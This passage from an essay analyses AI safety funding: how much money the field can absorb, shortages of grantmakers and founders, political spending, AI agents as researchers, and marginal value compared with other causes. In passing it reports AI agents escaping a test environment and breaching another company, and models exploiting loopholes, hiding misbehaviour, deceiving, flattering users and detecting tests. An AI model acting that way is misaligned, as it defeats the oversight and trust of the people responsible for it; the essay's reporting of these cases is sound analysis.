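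The estimate of what the field can use starts from too low a funding figure. Chuzeville puts funding in 2025 at $0.22 billion, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving alone gave about $400 million that year, and its figures for 11 philanthropic funders add up to about $554 million. Those funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, nearly twice the model's estimate of $0.92 billion for what the field can use in 2028. Some of those grants will last several years, and a strict definition of safety would exclude others. Even so, the model's estimate is probably too low unless much of the 2026 money goes unused or pays for poor work.

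The model's capacity then grows by an average of 49% a year from 2028 to 2035, whereas the number of staff grew by somewhere between 16% and 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. The table varies the starting capacity and the growth rate, and keeps the inflow at $6.84 billion. The higher starting capacity is the $554 million multiplied by 4.2, the model's growth factor between 2025 and 2028.

| Capacity in 2028 | Yearly growth in capacity | Year the field can use all the money | Money left waiting by then |
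|---|---|---|---|
| $0.92 billion (Chuzeville) | About 49% | 2033 | $20 billion |
| $0.92 billion | 25% | 2037 | $38 billion |
| $2.3 billion | 49% | 2031 | $10 billion |
| $2.3 billion | 25% | 2033 | $15 billion |

In every row, there is more money than the field can absorb for at least three years, so correcting the baseline doesn't remove the problem. A smaller inflow could remove it. If half as much money arrived, the field's capacity in the third row would catch up with the funding in 2029.

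Donors can invest the money until it is needed, but this helps little if dangerous AI arrives first. The money might also be lost. TNW points out that if AI share prices fell, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger. In 2022, a large new source of AI safety grants ended within months of its launch when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Some people had left other jobs to rely on those grants. Donors can reduce this risk by committing several years of funding up front, which would also help to avoid the kind of difficulties that followed the doubling of the NIH's budget.

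### Which people are missing?

If each full-time worker costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $6.84 billion would fund about 13,700 workers. The counts made in 2025 and early 2026 suggest that about 1,100–1,400 people work in AI safety.

Giving the money away would take far fewer people. Coefficient Giving estimates in a recruitment post that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, 70–230 grantmakers could handle $6.84 billion a year. Coefficient Giving already has about 70 staff working on AI safety, though not all of them investigate grants.

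The shortage still matters. According to the post, when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave about $40 million in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, after roughly tripling its staff. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the team had been leaving good projects unfunded because it lacked the time to assess them. But Hazell was judging his own organisation's recent grants, and most of their results aren't in yet.

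The commenter who named the five organisations doubted that grantmakers need to be so scarce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary staff who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving's recruiter replied that nearly all of those grants go to groups that have applied, while the new staff would spend much of their time creating new projects. That involves finding a gap, designing an organisation to fill it and recruiting a founder.

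Founders may be the harder group to find. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, another recruitment post, Coefficient Giving and other funders don't get promising applications for most of the work they want done. Examples include technology to verify international AI treaties, better reporting of AI incidents, and software to prevent the theft of AI models. Recruiters have a reason to emphasise shortages, but Coefficient Giving also closed a call for proposals so that staff could work on this, which is more convincing evidence than a claim in an advertisement.

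Junior researchers are easier to find. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. Coefficient Giving has hired several grantmakers straight from university, but says it can hire only a limited number without more experienced managers. A donor who pays for another training course may therefore only add applicants for the same few jobs.

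Some organisations have found ways to spend much more. The lab FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a governance team and train at least 20 fellows annually. The announcement describes plans, so we can't tell from it whether the work stayed as good.

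Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users, received a grant of about $36.6 million in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic that autumn. Funders had clearly paid for useful expertise, but these investigations relied on a few trusted specialists and on the companies' willingness to let them in, so doubling either group's budget wouldn't quickly double the number of investigations.

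Nonprofits also compete for staff with the companies they study. Senior machine-learning researchers at leading companies often earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. Berger told the news site Semafor that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. Philanthropists could match many of these salaries, but recruiting someone from a company's own safety team might add little to total safety work, while hiring someone who works on AI capabilities would add more. If nonprofits mostly bid for the same people, much of the money will go to higher pay, as often happens when research budgets rise quickly.

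### Can outside donors do 2 to 5 times as much good?

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one foundation, Good Ventures. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the organisation says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gives four reasons:

- Good Ventures chooses not to fund some excellent opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups.
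- Policy groups benefit from donors who suit their politics or country, and many grantees don't want most of their money to come from one source.
- Other funders can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. It admits that it was slow to increase funding for technical safety research.
- The field as a whole has too little money.

The first two reasons are the most persuasive. A grantee that wants at least half its money to come from other donors can accept another dollar from Good Ventures each time it raises one from someone else. That could double the value of an outside donation, but the gain is smaller if Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something nearly as good. The fourth reason doesn't explain why one donor's dollar would be worth more than another's, because a general shortage makes Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable too.

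Coefficient Giving made this estimate while trying to attract donors, and it doesn't show the calculation. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* offers a partial check by estimating that organisations outside Good Ventures' scope faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. This suggests that the advantage is real but smaller than Coefficient Giving estimated.

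Outside donors' advantage has probably shrunk since 2025. In the *AI safety funder bulletin*, expected giving by funders other than Coefficient Giving rises about fivefold from 2025 to 2026, from $154 million to $780 million, while Coefficient Giving's rises 2.5-fold. If returns are logarithmic and the two groups pay for different work, the outside donors' advantage would halve, to between 1 and 2.5 times. Much of the rise in outside funding comes from uncertain figures for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, so the advantage could have fallen by less. Outside donors would do better to look for grants that Good Ventures can't or won't make than to assume that any donation to AI safety has this advantage.

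### Could politics and publicity absorb billions?

Some people in the field think that donors who want to spend large amounts should look outside research. Advertising agencies, film studios and election campaigns already know how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so donors wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of researchers. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion, for example, and a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs about $10 million.

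They also argue that safety research achieves little if companies are free to ignore it. Most Americans tell pollsters they want safety rules for AI, but few treat AI as a priority. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, only 24% of voters rated AI as important to them, compared with 84% for the cost of living. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, spent $310,000.

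This is a good argument for spending more on politics, but it doesn't show that billions could be spent well. An industry-backed super PAC has about $125 million to spend on elections, and Meta plans to spend $65 million on state races. Matching both, along with the industry's lobbying, would cost about $300 million. Spending far beyond that might mainly provoke the industry to spend more.

An agency's ability to spend money also doesn't show how valuable the last advertisement is. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the risks of AI, opened in 786 American cinemas and sold only about 64,000 tickets. It might have reached a much larger audience on a streaming service, but a wide cinema release didn't guarantee one. Studies of election advertising, which mostly find little effect in general elections, are another reason for caution.

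Much of the new money can't pay for politics. Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and US law bars private foundations from supporting election campaigns and restricts their lobbying. Individual founders and employees face fewer restrictions, but voters may distrust a campaign for AI rules funded by an AI company's shares. Campaigns that anger the public could also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. A donor could test several campaigns for a few million dollars each and expand the ones that change votes or laws.

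### Can money buy research from AI agents?

If AI agents can do safety research, the field could spend more without first hiring thousands of people. Suppose 600 technical researchers each ran $2,000 worth of AI agents every working day. That would cost about $300 million a year, more than the whole field's 2025 budget in Chuzeville's model.

AI agents can already do some of this work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

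In that study, people had already identified the failures and found ways to measure them, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. Money can buy a lot of this kind of labour. It is less clear whether money can buy progress on failures nobody has noticed, or on the problem of models that behave well only when someone is testing them. AI companies can buy the same labour to make their models more capable.

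Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their answers with experts' labels. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

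Suppose one proposal in each pair would do $2 million worth of good and the other none. A funder choosing at random would get $1 million of good per grant on average. Relying on the best model would raise this to $1.2 million, and relying on a human with 77% accuracy, to $1.54 million. AI agents can therefore give the field more research to pay for, but they can't yet replace the grantmakers who choose between proposals.

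## Has growth since 2023 lowered the value of further AI safety work?

Staff at AI safety organisations grew 2.75-fold between 2022 and 2025, by the direct count. If nothing else changed, one more person's work now adds 36% as much value as it did in 2022 with logarithmic returns (η = 1), 60% as much if η = 0.5, and just as much with constant returns (η = 0). Other measures of growth give different results.

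| Measure | Growth | Value of the next unit if η = 1 | Value if η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, recalculated from the 2025 list (2022–2025) | 1.6 times | 64% | 80% |
| Technical staff (2022–2025) | 2 times | 50% | 71% |
| All staff, direct count (2022–2025) | 2.75 times | 36% | 60% |
| Giving by 11 philanthropic funders (2025–2026, expected) | 3.2 times | 31% | 56% |
| Non-technical staff (2022–2025) | 5 times | 20% | 45% |
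| Largest funder's commitments (2024–2026, expected) | 6 times | 17% | 41% |
| Safety papers at three conferences (2023–2025) | 7.4 times | 14% | 37% |

The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of η. Recalculating the 2022 figures from the 2025 list in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives 1.5-fold growth in technical staff and 1.7-fold growth in non-technical staff. This gap is smaller than the one in the table, which seems to show that policy work has become crowded much faster than technical work.

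For marginal value to stay the same, importance multiplied by tractability has to rise by the growth factor raised to the power η. Staff grew 2.75-fold, so the product would have to rise 2.75-fold if η = 1 and 1.7-fold if η = 0.5. Giving grew 3.2-fold, so it would have to rise 3.2-fold if η = 1 and 1.8-fold if η = 0.5.

Importance alone often can't rise 2.75-fold. Someone who thought in 2022 that AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would now have to think the chance was 27.5%. Someone who started at 40% would need 110%, which is impossible. So the people who were most worried in 2022 can't argue that the marginal value is unchanged unless they also argue that the problem has become more tractable. A 1.5-fold rise in importance and a 1.8-fold rise in tractability would be about enough.

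If η is below 1, tractability rises automatically as a field grows. If η is 0.5, a field that grows 2.75-fold gets 1.7 times as much from each 1% increase in resources. The 60% in the table already includes this effect, so a donor who raises that figure because a 1% increase now achieves more is counting the effect twice.

### Less time to do the work

The table uses the field's yearly size, but the value of research depends on the total work done before dangerous AI arrives. An earlier arrival leaves fewer years for that work, which can offset the field's growth.

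Suppose a donor in 2023 expected dangerous AI in 15 years and expected annual spending on AI safety to grow by 20% a year from $200 million. The field would have spent about $14 billion by the time dangerous AI arrived. By 2026 it has spent $1 billion, but its budget has jumped to $1.8 billion a year, and the donor still expects 20% growth. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar depends on when the donor now expects dangerous AI.

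| Years until dangerous AI, as judged in 2026 | Total spending by then | Value of the next dollar, relative to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $8 billion | 190% |
| 5 | $14 billion | about the same |
| 10 | $48 billion | 30% |
| 12 (no change of mind) | $72 billion | 20% |

Two donors who agree about the field's growth and about η can therefore disagree about whether its marginal value has fallen, if only one of them now expects transformative AI sooner. Many people have shortened their forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on the prediction site Metaculus fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five. The head of AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving also expects transformative AI sooner than before, citing rapid progress, AI companies' revenue and their own daily use of AI.

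But shorter timelines are bad for any plan that needed more time, as *Have we already lost?* points out. A ten-year research programme is worth very little if the deadline is in five years, however few people work on it. A donor with short timelines should therefore expect the marginal value of quick projects to have held up and that of slow ones to have fallen sharply.

Estimates of the value of safety work can easily count a shorter timeline twice. Suppose each doubling of total safety work cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, and a shorter deadline halves the total, so the remaining risk rises from 20% to 30%. The next dollar is then worth twice as much, because it removes twice as many percentage points of risk as before. A scorer might instead multiply importance by 1.5 because the risk is greater, double neglectedness because the field will do half as much work, and conclude that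 the dollar is worth three times as much. This overlooks a one-third fall in tractability, since doubling the work now removes 10 of 30 percentage points of risk rather than 10 of 20.

### Real systems, governments and better methods

Safety researchers now have real systems to study. Zershaaneh explains in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power* that the organisation's 2022 article made a mostly theoretical case that AI systems might seek power, while its replacement draws on recent experiments. Being able to run experiments makes the problem more tractable, and their results can raise or lower its importance. A donor may adjust both estimates, as long as each adjustment has its own reason.

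The findings so far are mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* reports that AI systems knowingly exploit loopholes, pursue goals nobody intended and try to hide misbehaviour. But it finds no substantial evidence that they are systematically trying to undermine human control, or that they develop dangerous power-seeking tendencies without prompting or manipulation. Models can also sometimes detect when researchers are testing them, which makes the tests less informative and offsets some of the gain in tractability.

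Methods have improved too, but people disagree about how much. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Have we already lost?* is more pessimistic about the ambitious research programmes that tried to solve large parts of the problem rigorously, and reports that none has been a massive success. Both could be right if ordinary engineering has made steady progress while the more ambitious programmes have stalled.

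If better methods have already removed a third of the risk from AI, the remaining problem is a third less important. That success is also evidence that further work will succeed, which raises tractability. A donor who counts only the higher tractability will overrate the next grant.

Governments can make safety research more useful by acting on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Singapore's AI safety institute hosts on its website, lists assessing the risk of losing control of AI as a research topic. That shows some official interest, but a list of priorities doesn't commit anyone to spending money or changing a law. Any money governments spend counts toward existing resources, and the staff they hire aren't in themselves a reason to think that extra staff would achieve more.

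None of these sources estimates how much tractability has changed. If η = 0.5, a 1.7-fold rise would be enough to cancel the growth in staff. A rise that large seems quite possible for experimental work on current models, but less plausible for theoretical work, which gains less from having better models to test.

### Who still calls it neglected?

In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* called AI risks "severely neglected" compared with many other world problems, and inferred that each additional person can make a bigger difference. It estimated that a few thousand people were then working on the most important risks, and compared this with the 3,000–4,000 employed by a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy.

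That comparison shows that AI safety is still small, but it doesn't show whether its marginal value has fallen. Taken at face value, its numbers suggest a large fall. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on catastrophic AI risks in 2022. If there are now 3,000, the next person is worth 10% as much as in 2022 with η = 1, or 32% as much with η = 0.5. The true fall is smaller, because the new estimate includes many people whom the old one missed.

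In its career guide, the organisation accepts that AI risks have become less neglected, but argues that "far too few people" work on them. It estimates that about 1,000 researchers work on AI alignment and control, and tells readers that by switching careers they could be among the first 10,000 people to help. With logarithmic returns, though, the 10,000th person would add a tenth as much as the 1,000th.

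Coefficient Giving thinks that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact. It expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", so it can concentrate on its biggest bets. This doesn't contradict 80,000 Hours, which mostly advises people on careers, because a field can have too few people even when it has plenty of money.

Others think the neglected work now lies outside the traditional field. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urges effective altruists to expand into topics such as the welfare of AI systems, their character, their effect on what people believe, and the danger that a few people use AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours suggests something similar and estimates that only tens of people work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power. If the number is 50, compared with 1,000 in alignment and control, the next person to work on concentration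 of power does 20 times as much good as the next person in alignment and control with η = 1, and about 4.5 times as much with η = 0.5. This assumes that the two problems are equally important and that the same model fits both.

That condition may not hold. These topics have few experienced people, so newcomers face the set-up work of any young field. Some topics also have few people because others tried them and left. Judging by the 2025 list, agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents would reason, shrank from about 17 people in 2022 to 8 in 2025, mainly because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped its technical work and moved into advocacy. Under the formula with η = 1, the next researcher there would be about twice as valuable as in 2022, but a researcher thinking of joining should first find out why the others left.

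Critics outside the field mostly dispute the problem's importance instead. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has called worries about extinction "preposterous", and 80,000 Hours cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's prediction that future AI systems will be tools under human control. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while people with a strong forecasting record put it at 0.38%. That is an eightfold difference in importance, larger than any fall in the first table. Both groups answered before the recent progress in AI, and 80,000 Hours expects that this progress would raise their estimates.

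### A donor's money and a researcher's time

Money has recently grown faster than staff. The 11 funders' giving was set to grow 3.2-fold between 2025 and 2026, while staff probably grew from about 1,100 to about 1,400, or 1.3-fold. This changes how much the next dollar and the next person add. In a simple model, the amount of work a field does is proportional to the square root of money × people, so doubling only one of them increases the work by about 41%.

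| Returns to the field's work | Value of the next dollar, relative to 2025 | Value of the next person, relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 31% | 79% |
| Square-root (η = 0.5) | 44% | 112% |

With square-root returns, the next person is worth more than in 2025 because each person now has more money to work with. The next dollar is worth less than half as much as it was then. The model exaggerates the gap to the extent that the money funders committed in 2026 is for later years. It also assumes that the new person is as good as those already in the field.

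In practice, candidates differ a great deal. In the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker writes that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the organisation often hires nobody instead of a slightly weaker candidate, and that it routinely fills fewer posts than planned. A participant in another forum discussion called AI safety hypercompetitive and thought that one more applicant would add very little. Both descriptions can be accurate for different jobs. The person who takes a job adds only a tenth of its value if the runner-up would do 90% as well, but all of it if nobody else is good enough. That tenfold difference is larger than the effect of the field's growth, so a researcher would learn more by asking employers about the runner-up than by counting the field's staff.

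Donors need to know whether large grants still buy as much as they did. Coefficient Giving recently approved its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. That is at least 2.7 times as much per year as before, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, so there is no sign that growth has raised the cost of each unit of capacity. But Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries, and raises for existing staff buy little new work unless they keep people from leaving.

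Early donors to AI safety had an advantage that, according to Berger, today's donors can't fully recover. When Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, the field was so small that its money went mainly to training people and starting research centres, and the benefits of that work compounded. Some money can still do this. Coefficient Giving hopes that building organisations now will prepare them to use future donations well, and it considers money today more valuable than money in two years. A donor who merely adds to a well-funded group's reserves gets neither benefit.

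### Has AI safety fallen behind other causes?

A fall in AI safety's marginal value lowers its ranking only if the marginal value of other causes falls less, and funding for those causes is growing too. Coefficient Giving is lowering its bar for global health and wellbeing by about half as it gives more. If that halves the value of the next dollar there, and the value of the next AI safety dollar falls to 31% of its 2025 level, AI safety's value relative to global health falls to 62% of what it was. If the value of the next AI safety dollar falls only to 56%, its relative value rises slightly.

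These changes are small compared with the gaps some people see between causes. 80,000 Hours thinks working on AI risks is plausibly 100 times as impactful as the best global health programmes, because of the stakes and because AI risks get under 1% as much investment as global health. Someone who accepts that figure has no reason to change their ranking because of a threefold fall in the value of further AI safety work.

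The ranking is less secure for someone more sceptical about both the risk and the heuristic. Suppose they attribute the whole hundredfold advantage to the funding gap and think η is 0.5, which reduces the advantage to tenfold. If they also think the risk is an eighth of 80,000 Hours' estimate, AI safety is only 1.3 times as good as global health. The growth in giving reduces that to 0.7, so global health moves ahead. Halving the value of the next global health dollar then puts AI safety ahead again, at 1.4. These differences are well within the error of the estimates, so this person would do better to compare particular grants.

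Farm animal welfare is more sensitive to new money because it is smaller. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending on ending factory farming at about $400 million a year. The 11 funders gave 1.4 times that to AI safety in 2025 and should give about 4.5 times that in 2026. If spending on farm animals stayed level and returns were logarithmic in both fields, AI safety's growth would make an extra dollar for farm animals 3.2 times as valuable, relative to an extra dollar for AI safety, as it was in 2025.

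Funding for farm animal welfare probably won't stay level. Coefficient Giving is significantly increasing its grants in the area, and the Associated Press reports that nonprofits working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees. Another $400 million a year for farm animal welfare would halve the value of the next dollar given to it, while the same increase for AI safety would reduce the value of the next dollar there by only 18%. A few large donors could therefore reverse most of the recent shift in favour of animals.

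Forecasts about AI affect the other causes as well. A company's promise to stop using caged eggs by 2035 is worth less if AI might transform farming, or end civilisation, before then. Bednets lose less value. If a bednet saves a child who would then live another 60 years, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in five years reduces the expected benefit by only about 9%. Short timelines are a reason for donors to prefer quick results within global health, but little reason to leave it unless they think a catastrophe is both likely and close.
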